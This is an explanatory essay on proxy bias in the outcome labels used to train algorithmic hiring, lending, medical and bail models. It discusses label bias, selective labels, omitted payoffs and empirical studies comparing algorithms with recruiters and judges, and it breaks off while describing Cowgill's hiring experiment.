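# Proxy bias in output variables and the measured accuracy of algorithmic decision systems

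## What an algorithm predicts and what the decision is about

Employers, hospitals, banks and courts use algorithms to help decide whom to hire, treat, lend to or release. Most of these systems are built with supervised machine learning. A developer collects past cases, each with some features (such as a person's schooling, earlier jobs and postcode) and a recorded outcome, and uses a procedure to find a rule connecting the features to the outcome. The rule, called a model, then estimates the outcome for new people. The method needs a recorded outcome, but the qualities these decisions should depend on, like being a good employee or needing care, are seldom recorded. So the developer picks something that is recorded as a stand-in, or proxy, for the quality. Proxy bias is a systematic gap between a proxy and what it stands for. When the outcome has this bias, it affects both the model and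 its published accuracy figures.

### A hiring tool

An employer with far more applicants than it can interview wants to hire good employees. As the law professor Ignacio Cofone points out in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (2025), no data exist on whether an applicant will be good at the job, because the applicant has not done it yet. The employer does have records of earlier applicants and the outcome of each application, so the designer of a screening tool trains a model to estimate how closely a new applicant resembles the people the company hired before.

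Four things are easy to confuse here. The decision criterion, Y*, is the quality the decision should be based on, in this case whether the applicant would be a good employee. The output variable is the measurable quantity the model estimates instead, here resemblance to past hires. The label, Y, is the recorded value of the output variable for one past case, which is 1 if the company hired the applicant and 0 if it rejected them. The prediction, Ŷ, is the model's estimate for a case, usually a score between 0 and 1 that the company converts into a yes or a no by choosing a cut-off.

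Suppose a woman applied in 2019 and got a rejection letter. Her label is 0, so a model score of 0.1 counts as a good prediction. Her Y* is whether she would have done the job well, and nobody ever found that out.

Resemblance to past hires is only one possible stand-in for being a good employee. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes an employer who wants personable sales staff but cannot measure personability, and so defines a good employee as the person with the highest predicted sales. Universities must also choose a measure when they build models of "student success", the running example in *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021). Success could mean grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of a later employer or salary after graduation. Even a small change of definition can matter. If minority students face extra difficulties in their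 first year, a university that admits students on predicted first-year grades may turn away more of them than one that uses predicted second-year grades.

### From target variables to constructs

Data miners call the output variable the target variable, and it entered the debate about discrimination law under that name. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, published in the *California Law Review* in 2016, examine how each step of building a model can lead to unintended discrimination against a protected group, starting with the choice of target. The 2014 draft says that the definition of a good employee "is not a given." An employer has to tie it to something measurable, such as higher sales, shorter production time or longer tenure, and each choice may harm protected groups to a different degree. Barocas and Selbst repeated the point in *Written Testimony of Solon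 Barocas* (2015), addressed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces American employment discrimination laws. The testimony says that reasonable people will disagree about what "good" means, and that a model only estimates whichever definition the employer has picked.

They were worried about a test in American law, which lets an employer defend a practice that falls harder on a protected group if the results of the practice predict future employment outcomes. These models are built to predict, so one could meet that test while reproducing old prejudice, provided the prejudice had also influenced the outcome.

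Passi and Barocas later spent six months with a corporate data science team to study how developers choose the output variable. The team was working on car loans for a special financing project. The people involved negotiated the definition of the problem throughout the project and rarely considered moral questions explicitly. The available data often shaped the question. A study of one team cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that developers do not simply derive the output variable from what the employer wants.

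A second line of work treats this as a measurement problem. *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)*, a 2016 set of lecture slides by Barocas, already places the term "construct validity" under the remark that the right target is often not obvious. The term comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure qualities they cannot observe, such as intelligence or political ideology, which they call constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct its users say it captures.

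*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies this framework to algorithms. It argues that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness are "direct results" of mismatches between a construct and the procedure that turns it into numbers. Its worked cases include measures of teacher effectiveness, the risk that a defendant reoffends and the benefit a patient would get from extra care. These few cases don't establish what share of all harms has this cause, but they do show that the same fault occurs in schools, courts and hospitals. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) survey algorithms that make decisions about people by predicting their future, and list "target-construct mismatch" as a recurring shortcoming.

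One of Jacobs and Wallach's simpler examples separates two assumptions that can go wrong. Suppose an agency wants to know a person's socioeconomic status, *s*, and uses income, *i*, as a stand-in. It has to assume something about how status relates to income, and also about how the income in its files, *î*, relates to the person's actual income. The crudest assumptions are that each pair is equal, so *s* = *i* and *î* = *i*. Together they give *s* = *î*, which means the agency treats the income in its files as the person's status.

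Either assumption can fail while the other holds. If a pensioner has a large house and a small pension, her income can be recorded correctly and still be a poor measure of her status. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system got income itself wrong, in a case that Jacobs and Wallach take from Human Rights Watch. The system added up wages over a rolling one-month window that began when the person applied. Somebody who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefit as a result.

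### Facts that a record misreports and values that a quantity replaces

Cofone's paper, a draft he wrote for the WeRobot conference of 2025, extends this to values. Earlier work on proxy bias, he writes, had explained how labels serve as proxies for facts of the ground-truth kind, and the same holds of output variables as proxies for normative facts. A normative fact is one whose content includes a value judgement: that someone is a good employee, say, or deserves a place at a university. (Cofone needs the claim for a further argument, that making a model fairer need not make it less accurate.)

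The claim combines two different kinds of gap. The first arises when a record misreports a fact. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score defendants, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", as Jacobs and Wallach note. Whether a released man commits another offence in those two years is a matter of fact, even if only he knows it. The arrest record is wrong in some cases, since many offences lead to no arrest and police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. Cofone writes that even a maximally accurate estimate of rearrest may therefore overstate or understate the chance that the person reoffends. An observer who saw everything could find and correct the errors in the record without settling any question of values.

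In the hiring problem, the same observer watches a saleswoman for ten years and knows every sale, every lost customer, and every colleague the saleswoman trained or drove out. The observer still cannot say whether the saleswoman was a good employee until somebody decides how much her sales matter relative to her effect on colleagues. More records will not remove the need for that decision. Resemblance to past hires is an even less direct measure of a good employee, because it comes from what recruiters once decided about other people.

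The earlier analysis of how models are trained and tested applies whether the unmeasured target is a fact about crime or a judgement about merit. In both cases, the developer fits the model to a proxy and checks it against the same proxy. The word "bias" is harder to apply to merit, because it implies a systematic gap between the proxy and a true value, and philosophers dispute whether merit has a definite value.

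Cofone does not keep the two gaps as far apart as his sentence suggests. His main worked example of bias in an output variable is rearrest, which is an imperfect measure of reoffending, an ordinary fact. The example still works because a decision about release contains both gaps. Rearrest stands in for reoffending, which in turn stands in for the danger to the public that a parole board cares about. How dangerous a person is depends partly on how one weighs a theft against an assault.

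Cofone sets aside a related fault that economists call omitted payoff bias. It occurs when a model predicts one outcome correctly but leaves out others that the decision-maker also cares about. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a university that predicts which students risk low grades and so neglects a goal for the student body as a whole, such as diversity. The grades may measure exactly what the university thinks they measure, but the university also has other goals.

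### Proxies among the inputs

Much of the literature uses the word "proxy" for a model's inputs rather than its outputs. An input proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected trait. For example, a lender is not allowed to use race, so its programmers remove race from the data. The model then learns to use the zip code, the American postcode, instead. Because many neighbourhoods are racially homogeneous, the model sorts people much as it would have with race included. If the programmers also remove the zip code, another feature partly replaces it. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem in *Algorithmic Bias*.

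Barocas and Selbst told the employment commission about Evolv, a firm whose tools estimated how soon workers would quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. The firm knew that distance could correlate with race wherever housing is segregated, and it left the feature out, but other companies kept it.

*Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) examines when a feature counts as a proxy for a protected trait. On one account, which Hellman takes from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, a feature is a proxy when it predicts the model's target only because it correlates with the protected trait. This fits the case of an insurer that may not use genetic tests but notices who belongs to a Facebook support group for a genetic disease. It fits poorly with the use of zip codes in lending, because a zip code also reflects wealth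 and income and would still predict repayment if race were held constant. On other accounts, whether a feature is a proxy depends on a history of injustice behind the correlation, or on what the decision-maker intended. Hellman concludes that choosing among these accounts requires first saying what discrimination is and why certain traits deserve protection.

All of these accounts take T as given. Hellman's T is whatever the bank or employer wants to predict, and the question is which features may help to predict it. Proxy bias in an output variable is a defect in T itself, and it can occur with or without an input proxy. An employer could remove every feature that correlates with sex and still train its model on the decisions of recruiters who disliked hiring women, because removing features doesn't change the labels. Conversely, a firm with flawless records of who quit could predict quitting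 from commuting distance. The label would be sound, so any objection to the model would concern discrimination rather than mismeasurement.

### Bias and noise in labels

Labels can be wrong without being biased. Jacobs and Wallach explain the difference with height. If someone measures a person many times with a ruler, each reading equals the true height plus an error: *ĥ* = *h* + *ε*. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average approaches the true height as the number of readings grows. On dating websites, people report their own heights, and research that Jacobs and Wallach cite found that both men and women overstate theirs, men more often and by more. Collecting more profiles will not correct the average, which stays too high, especially for men.

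Label noise is error in the label that is random with respect to a person's group and features, as when a clerk enters one record in fifty wrongly, regardless of whom it concerns. Label bias is proxy bias in the label, and it matters most where it differs between groups, as when managers overlook good work by one group of employees. Some authors call it target variable bias. Fazelpour and Danks observe that it can arise even between two people who perform equally well, if their assessors perceive them differently. They define bias neutrally, as systematic deviation from some norm or standard, so the same predictions can be unbiased by one standard, such as agreement with the hiring records, and badly biased by another.

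However, a difference in labels between groups does not by itself prove label bias. Johnson imagines a data set in which most old people are labelled "bad with computers". A prejudiced labeller may have applied this label to people who were fine with computers, or the labels may be correct because society has shut old people out and left them worse with computers. The two data sets could look identical, but only the prejudiced labeller's labels misstate people's ability. The correct labels may still reflect a different injustice.

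### What the published figures measure

Developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with the labels on past cases they kept out of training. They can calculate several figures from this comparison.

Measured accuracy is the share of cases in which the prediction agrees with the label. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom the model marks as positive. The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive label whom the model marks as negative. Positive predictive value is the share of positive predictions that agree with the label. A model is well calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the people it scores at 0.7 have a positive label. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly drawn person with a positive label gets a higher score than a randomly drawn person with a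 negative one.

Each of these definitions refers to the label. Replacing the label with the decision criterion gives a second version of each figure. For measured accuracy, the second version is true accuracy, which is how often predictions agree with Y* in cases where Y* has a definite value. Writers easily switch between the two. Cofone defines accuracy as the share of correct classifications with regard to "the model's prediction objective", a phrase he later uses for the decision criterion, but in much of the paper he means accuracy with respect to the output variable. Readers have to check which he means in each sentence.

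### A population of 1,000 applicants

An invented population makes the quantities easier to distinguish because, unlike in real life, we can know Y* for everyone. Suppose a company has 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B, and 250 in each group would truly be good employees. The company's records mark all 250 of these applicants in group A as good, but only 150 of the 250 in group B. They mark nobody else as good.

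| Group | Applicants | Truly good (Y* = 1) | Good according to the records (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| B | 500 | 250 | 150 |

The errors all run in the same direction and all concern group B, so the example contains label bias but no noise. Real records would contain both. The invented company also has an entry for everyone, whereas real records would have gaps, because a company learns how people perform only if it hires them. Fazelpour and Danks discuss this as the selective labels problem. The example also assumes, in its Y* column, that each of the 1,000 people either is or is not a good employee, which some philosophers would deny.

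## How labels take on the bias of their source

The invented company's records missed 100 of the 250 good employees in group B and none in group A. Real records are wrong for several reasons, and each produces its own pattern of error. The problem usually starts when a developer has to take a label from records kept for another purpose.

### Why designers use the labels they have

Supervised learning needs many cases labelled with the same kind of outcome, and organisations hold that many records for only a few outcomes, such as payments, arrests, grades and hires. Cofone observes that the designer's ideal decision criterion is probably not among them.

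A company that wants a model to help it choose a tax accountant has to trade off how relevant its labels are against how many it has. Labels from earlier hires for that post would be the most relevant, but the company may have made only a dozen such hires in ten years, too few to train on. It has made thousands of hires across all its jobs, but a label that pools accountants with drivers and receptionists is a poor guide to who would make a good accountant. Cofone mentions another option, using hires for the same post across the industry, though this brings in other employers' standards.

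Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a target variable. The interviewees mostly started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough, whereas social scientists traditionally decide what to measure and design a test for it before collecting data. The data scientists wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, cheap, usable in other settings and easy for a model to predict. When a candidate failed one of these criteria, they might swap it for another or combine several outcomes into one. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this is, although the car-loan team that Passi and Barocas followed also switched outcomes when the data for its first choice was unavailable.

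It is risky to choose a label for its predictability, because a biased label can be easier to predict than the quality it stands for. If recruiters have always rejected applicants without a degree, a model can predict many of their decisions from a single column of data. Job performance is harder to predict because it depends on much that no file contains. A developer who tries both labels and keeps the one the model predicts more accurately will therefore choose the recruiters' decisions.

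*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) warns against this opportunistic approach and recommends that developers agree on the problem with the people involved before looking at any data. It also notes that some qualities are impossible to observe, such as whether a person committed an undetected crime. Others, such as a patient's detailed health needs, are only expensive to measure, so a hospital with a poor label for them could pay for a better one.

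### Decisions that change what happens

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies five sources of bias in labels: outcome measurement error, intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding. It explains them with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it influences. Besides Y\* and Y, the diagram contains the features in the files (X), whatever else the human decision-maker knew (Z) and their decision (D). X and Z both influence D. In hiring, X might be an applicant's CV and Z the impression the applicant made at interview.

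Which of the five sources can occur depends partly on whether there is also an arrow from D to the outcome. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two parables. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying it does not change the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug may change the patient's health, and will then see the outcome with the drug or without it, but never both. Measurement error can occur in either situation, but the other four sources occur only when the decision affects the outcome or determines whether anyone observes it, as it does in hiring, lending, bail and medicine.

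Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 studies of people making decisions with the help of an algorithm. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the label as identical to the quality it was meant to measure, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions had no effect on outcomes. The findings of those 66 studies may not carry over to a court or a hospital.

### Errors in what gets recorded

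Outcome measurement error is label bias in the record itself, which occurs when something other than the quality being measured influences what gets written down. It helps to separate three cases because the direction of the error is not the same in all of them.

Employers often use managers' reviews as the label for job performance. The data then contains the manager's opinion of an employee but no direct record of the work. If the manager is prejudiced against a group, the labels understate that group's performance.

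Labels can also be biased when every entry is true, if some groups are watched more closely than others. Suppose every worker in a warehouse breaks a safety rule ten times a year. Cameras catch eight of each night worker's breaches, but the day shift has no cameras, and its supervisor notices only two per worker. Night workers then look four times as careless as day workers, though both break the rule equally often. When the recorded event is something bad, the more closely watched group looks worse. Arrest records have the same problem wherever police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others.

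Unequal access to care can bias medical labels. A stroke enters a hospital's records only if a doctor diagnoses it, so the records undercount strokes among people who live far from a hospital or cannot afford one. These people look healthier than they are, and a programme for the sick may exclude them as a result. Medical spending understates their need for the same reason.

The last two errors can affect the same group. A poor neighbourhood may have too many recorded arrests and too few recorded illnesses. Both errors harm its residents, because arrests lead to punishment and diagnoses lead to help.

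How far the errors depend on the person also matters. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish between random noise, errors that are more common for either positive or negative cases, and errors that vary with people's features, including their group. The invented company's errors vary with group. Good employees in group A always get a positive label, while those in group B get one with probability 0.6 (150/250). If the probability were 0.6 in both groups, the records would understate the number of good employees without favouring either group.

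### When a decision changes the outcome

A school gives tutoring to the pupils it thinks most likely to fail, and many of them then pass. A model trained on the results will treat similar pupils as low-risk. The school has recorded what happened with tutoring, but it needs to know what would have happened without it. Because of this intervention effect, the label understates the original risk when the intervention helps, and the error is largest for the high-risk people who respond best, as Guerdan and colleagues report from earlier work by Coston and others. A school that used this model to assign tutors could withdraw help from the pupils who gained most from it.

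Bail records have a milder version of the problem. A defendant who has paid $5,000 has a reason to come back to court, so a record of good attendance understates the risk of releasing the same person without payment.

Researchers write the two possible outcomes as Y(0), what happens without the intervention, and Y(1), what happens with it. Only one of the two occurs for any one person. A school choosing whom to tutor usually tries to estimate Y(0), how a student would do without tutoring. A bank choosing whom to lend to needs to estimate Y(1), whether the applicant would repay if given the loan.

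Y(0), the outcome without the programme, can be the wrong thing to predict, even if the prediction is perfect. If the aim is to do as much good as possible, people should be selected by the difference the programme makes to them, Y(1) − Y(0). Liu and colleagues describe an American scheme that required unemployed people to use employment services if a model predicted they would stay on benefits for a long time. A 2003 evaluation by Black and others found that the predicted length of stay was generally unrelated to how much people gained from the services. The scheme could still put the worst-off first, but that choice would have to be defended on moral grounds, not on the grounds that they gained the most.

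### People whose outcomes nobody learns

Suppose the hypothetical company drops its old records and uses a better label, job performance after one year, which it records without error. It hires 200 of the 1,000 applicants.

| Group | Hired | Hired and good | Rejected | Rejected but good (unknown to the company) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 120 | 340 | 130 |
| B | 40 | 36 | 460 | 214 |

The company knows that 156 of its 200 hires turned out well, but not that 344 of the 800 applicants it rejected would also have done well. Its records are consistent with any number of good employees among those 800, from none to all of them, so the share of good applicants overall could be anywhere from 15.6 to 95.6 percent. Because of selective labels, the company learns within a year that it made a bad hire but never learns that it rejected a good applicant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when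 humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the data for judging a new system therefore come from the same decisions the system is supposed to improve.

An employer can avoid the blanks by going back to hiring decisions as the label, since every applicant was either hired or rejected. But then the 344 good applicants who were rejected all get an incorrect 0 instead of a blank. The employer has to choose between a label that covers every applicant but reflects the recruiters' opinions and a better label that covers only the applicants they hired.

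Selection bias arises because people with labels differ from people without them. In the table, the company hired 32 percent of group A and 8 percent of group B, so a model has four times as many examples from A to learn from. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that models of re-arrest perform worse for groups that judges have often denied bail. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of release decisions. A defendant's chance of getting a label therefore depends partly on race.

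The resulting error can favor the group that recruiters or judges treated worse. In the table, the recruiters held group B to a higher standard, so 90 percent of their hires from B are good, against 75 percent from A. A model trained on these labels could rate group B above group A, although the two groups of applicants are equally good. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this "bias reversal". One of their examples is police searches, where an officer learns whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only by searching. If officers search one group on weaker suspicion, they will find contraband on a smaller share of the people they search, and the group will look more innocent. If the company had used hiring decisions as its label, the same recruiters would have made group B look worse, so knowing that past decisions were prejudiced is not enough to tell which way the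 label errs.

Confounding makes it harder to fill in the missing results of rejected applicants. If recruiters had relied only on the CV, the company could estimate how rejected applicants would have done from the results of hired applicants with similar CVs. But recruiters also use what they see at interview. Suppose they hire a few people with thin CVs who impressed them, and these hires do well. A model that uses only CVs will predict that people with thin CVs do well, and will overrate the ones who did not impress. This happens because what the recruiters saw at interview influenced both the decision and the outcome but was not recorded. If the recruiters misread what they saw, the model will underrate the rejected applicants instead.

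According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail even when there is no such hidden information. This can happen when recruiters are too consistent. If they reject every applicant without a degree, the company has no hired applicants without degrees to learn from. Inconsistent recruiters leave better data because they hire some people who would normally be turned away. In the model in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019), such noisy decisions work rather like an experiment, and an algorithm can learn from them that the usual decision was wrong.

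### Bail judges of differing leniency

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju et al., 2017; journal version 2018) used inconsistency of this sort to compare an algorithm with judges. Soon after an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under state law, the judge must consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. The data contained 758,027 such decisions from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 73.6 percent of the defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released failed to appear. The jailed defendants had no label because they had no opportunity to miss a court date.

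The researchers trained their model on released defendants and then estimated the risk for all defendants. Judges had released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and been very reluctant to jail people.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse and period see similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, who all had labels. They then had the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until its release rate matched that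 of the stricter judges. They needed no missing outcomes, because the algorithm never released anyone a judge had jailed.

The stricter judges jailed an extra 6.6 percentage points of defendants, which reduced failures to appear by 9.9 percent. With the same amount of jailing, the algorithm reduced them by 20.1 percent, and it could match the judges' 9.9 percent by raising the jailing rate only 2.8 points. The stricter judges could have drawn all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only about a third came from that group, so reluctance to jail people cannot explain the difference.

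The comparison would be unfair if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risks not recorded in the files. The people they released would then be safer than their files indicate, and a model trained on them would underestimate how often defendants released by the stricter judges fail to appear in court. When the researchers trained such a model, its estimates were about right.

They also ran a simulation in which the algorithm could release people whom judges had jailed. This simulation did need the missing labels, which they filled in using released defendants with similar files. With release rates unchanged, failures to appear fell by about 25 percent. Alternatively, the city could jail about 42 percent fewer people with no more failures to appear. Confounding could bias these figures. In the researchers' example, judges never release a young defendant with a gang tattoo, and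 the files do not mention tattoos. The method would then assign all young defendants the lower risk of those without one. In the worst case, where everyone jailed by the lenient judges would have failed to appear, 58 percent of the estimated reduction remained. The comparison with stricter judges is stronger evidence because it uses only outcomes that occurred.

The method fills in missing labels, and it works well here partly because the existing labels are accurate, since a court knows who turned up. It could also fill in missing re-arrest labels, but it would not correct for the difference between re-arrest and reoffending.

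### Goals that the label leaves out

Omitted payoff bias could still undermine these results, because an algorithm that beats judges at predicting missed court dates may make worse decisions if judges have other goals. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because the law limits judges to a few goals in those decisions. Sentencing depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the risk of reoffending, so a better forecast of reoffending would not show that an algorithm could pass better sentences.

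The researchers checked the goals they could measure. At the judges' own release rate, an algorithm trained only on missed court dates also reduced re-arrests by 11.1 percent, and re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 percent. The share of Black and Hispanic people in jail rose slightly, from 88.9 to 90.1 percent, but the researchers could hold it at the judges' level and lose almost none of the gain. They had no data on defendants' jobs or families. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024), in its own report on New York's judges, raises the possibility that a judge may be more lenient towards a defendant with unusual family circumstances. A judge who knowingly accepts a higher risk for that reason has not mispredicted the risk.

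Rambachan later analysed 758,027 New York decisions to see how far judges' own values could explain them. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that he found at least 32 percent of the judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility, which roughly means choosing what works out best on average by one's own values. This suggests that omitted goals do not explain all of the judges' disagreements with the algorithm.

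Omitted payoff bias is easy to confuse with a bad proxy. Suppose an employer wants salespeople who sell a lot and treat their colleagues well, and trains a model on sales figures. If the figures are correct, the label measures one goal properly but leaves out the other, which is omitted payoff bias. If the employer credits senior staff with deals that their assistants closed, the label is a bad proxy for selling itself. The employer can address the omitted goal by adding a measure of how people treat their colleagues, but must correct the sales records to fix the bad proxy.

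*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a bad proxy from outside employment. A recommender system predicts what people will click on, but its designers want to know what people like. People often click mindlessly, so clicks mismeasure what they like.

Which fault a label has can depend on how broadly the employer defines the criterion. If the criterion is selling, correct sales figures measure it well but leave out another goal, such as treating colleagues well. The same figures are a poor measure if the criterion is being a good employee and that includes how a person treats colleagues. A label can also have several faults at once. Some schools have hired teachers partly on a "value-added" score, which estimates how much a teacher improves pupils' results. Guerdan and colleagues list omitted payoffs, measurement error and selection bias among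 the score's problems.

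## Employee quality measured by hiring decisions, ratings and output

Teachers' value-added scores are one of many attempts to measure how well somebody works. Personnel psychologists, who design and test hiring methods, have argued over such measures since the mid-twentieth century. They use "criterion" to mean the recorded measure, which is the label, not the decision criterion, Y\*.

### The criterion problem

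Early personnel researchers looked for tests that would predict their employers' obvious problems, such as accidents and staff turnover. By mid-century they had produced hundreds of studies of how well tests predict performance. According to *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (Gottfredson, 1991), these studies showed that researchers had taken far more care over the tests than over the measures of performance. Wherry wrote in 1957, "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully", and he and other critics accused researchers of using whichever performance measure was most available.

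A company can check a hiring test by waiting a year and comparing the scores with its measure of job performance, but it has no comparable way to check that measure. This is the criterion problem. As Gottfredson puts it, there is generally no "ultimate" criterion. Even people who do the same job find it hard to agree on what counts as doing it well. The American military developed at least 16 kinds of measure to validate its enlistment standards, ranging from work samples and computer simulations to supervisors' overall ratings. Gottfredson expected that even measures designed to capture the same thing would capture somewhat different kinds of performance, so choosing among them means judging how much the organisation values each kind.

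Psychologists call a measure of performance deficient if it omits part of performance, and contaminated if it includes something else. A shop assistant's sales figures are deficient because they leave out her training of new colleagues, and contaminated because they depend on how busy her shop is. Deficiency resembles what economists call omitted payoff bias. Either fault can produce label bias. If a manager sends women to the quieter shops, their sales will understate their skill. If women do more of the training, the figures will miss more of their work.

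Random error does less harm when a performance measure is used only to choose hiring tests. Gottfredson explains that, with a large enough sample, a company using a noisier measure of the same performance will choose the same tests, give them proportionally lower weights, and hire the same people. The error does matter to an employee whose own promotion depends on the score. But a larger sample does not remove contamination that correlates with sex or race.

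| Stand-in | What it records | What it leaves out | Whose bias it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past hiring or interview decisions | Whom recruiters or interviewers chose | Everything that happened after the decision | Recruiters and interviewers |
| Resemblance to top performers | Features shared with the staff a company values most | Ability in people with other backgrounds | Whoever hired and rated the present staff |
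| Supervisor ratings | A manager's opinion of someone's work | Work the manager never sees | The manager |
| Promotion | A decision that someone suits a different job | Good work by people who stay in their posts | Managers who promote or who hand out prominent projects |
| Length of stay | The date on which someone left | How well they worked and why they left | Managers and colleagues who drive some people out |
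| Counts of output | Units sold, made or written | Quality, and help given to others | Whoever assigns shifts, territories and tasks |

### Copying past decisions

*A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, *British Medical Journal*, 1988) describes a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London built to reproduce its selectors' decisions when screening application forms for interview. The program's author studied how the selectors graded applicants and adjusted it until, by 1982, its grades had a correlation of 90 to 95 percent with theirs. It marked applicants down for being women or for having non-European-sounding names. The Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced British law on race discrimination, found that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview for these reasons. The program's close agreement with the selectors was a sign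 that it had reproduced their prejudice along with the rest of their judgement.

Amazon's recruiting tool is better known but is weaker evidence about labels. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Reuters, 2018) reports that a team at the company began building models in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team trained them on ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers neutralised those terms but could not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters' sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. The report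 does not state which outcome the models were trained to predict, so it is unclear how much of the bias came from biased decisions and how much from the shortage of women in the training data.

Some employers compare applicants only with their best current staff, but they still need a rating or an output count to decide who the best are. Top performers are also few, and a small group will share many features by chance. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) mention an audit of one résumé-screening model whose two most favoured features were the name Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. They suggest that a model may favour lacrosse players because social status or cultural fit has helped people get through hiring in the past. Recruiters can have similar tastes. One at an elite firm, quoted in an ethnography they cite, said of an applicant, "She plays squash.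 Anyone who plays squash I love".

### Models that did better than the recruiters

A model trained on human choices can choose better than the people it replaces. Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications made between 2016 and 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of the applicants after reading their résumés, without meeting them. The rest had several interviews, and the hiring team then graded them on technical skill, communication and cultural fit and voted on whether to hire them. About one in ten interviewees received an offer and accepted it. The researchers defined an applicant's quality as the likelihood of being hired if interviewed, so a good applicant is one who meets the company's own standards, whatever they are, and accepts the job.

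The study compared the recruiters with two algorithms. An ordinary supervised model picks the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. An exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, so between two applicants with the same estimate, it picks the one whose estimate is less certain. The company learns more from interviewing that person and can use what it learns in later rounds.

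| Who picks the interviewees | Interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Women among interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Supervised model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models would have picked. The researchers filled these gaps with the results of interviewed applicants who had similar résumés. That is safer here than with bail judges, because judges also see defendants in court, while these recruiters had little to go on except the résumé. The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and the applicants strict recruiters selected did no better at interview than those lenient recruiters selected. If the recruiters had been spotting talent that the data missed, the strict ones' choices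 should have done better.

The models could improve on the recruiters because their label came from the interviewers, who decided which of the recruiters' picks passed. The data therefore contained evidence of the recruiters' mistakes but not of the interviewers'. If interviewers undervalued Black candidates, the supervised model would learn to avoid Black applicants, and this would raise its measured hiring rate. The exploring model's results are more reassuring, since it picked far more Black and Hispanic applicants and its estimated hiring rate was still well over twice the recruiters'.

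It is much less certain whether the models would have found better workers. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had a performance rating. Among the few hires Li and colleagues could check, those recruiters would have been most eager to interview were less likely to get the top rating. The models' scores tended to rise with ratings, but the relationship was often too weak to distinguish from chance. People with ratings are also an unusual group because they had passed every earlier stage.

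Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested a hiring algorithm in an experiment and tracked the selected candidates who were hired. A large company hiring software engineers trained the algorithm on several hundred thousand earlier applications. It counted everyone who had received an offer as a success and everyone else as a failure, including people who were never interviewed. The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. The company picked half of these at random for an automatic interview and sent the other half to its human screeners as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

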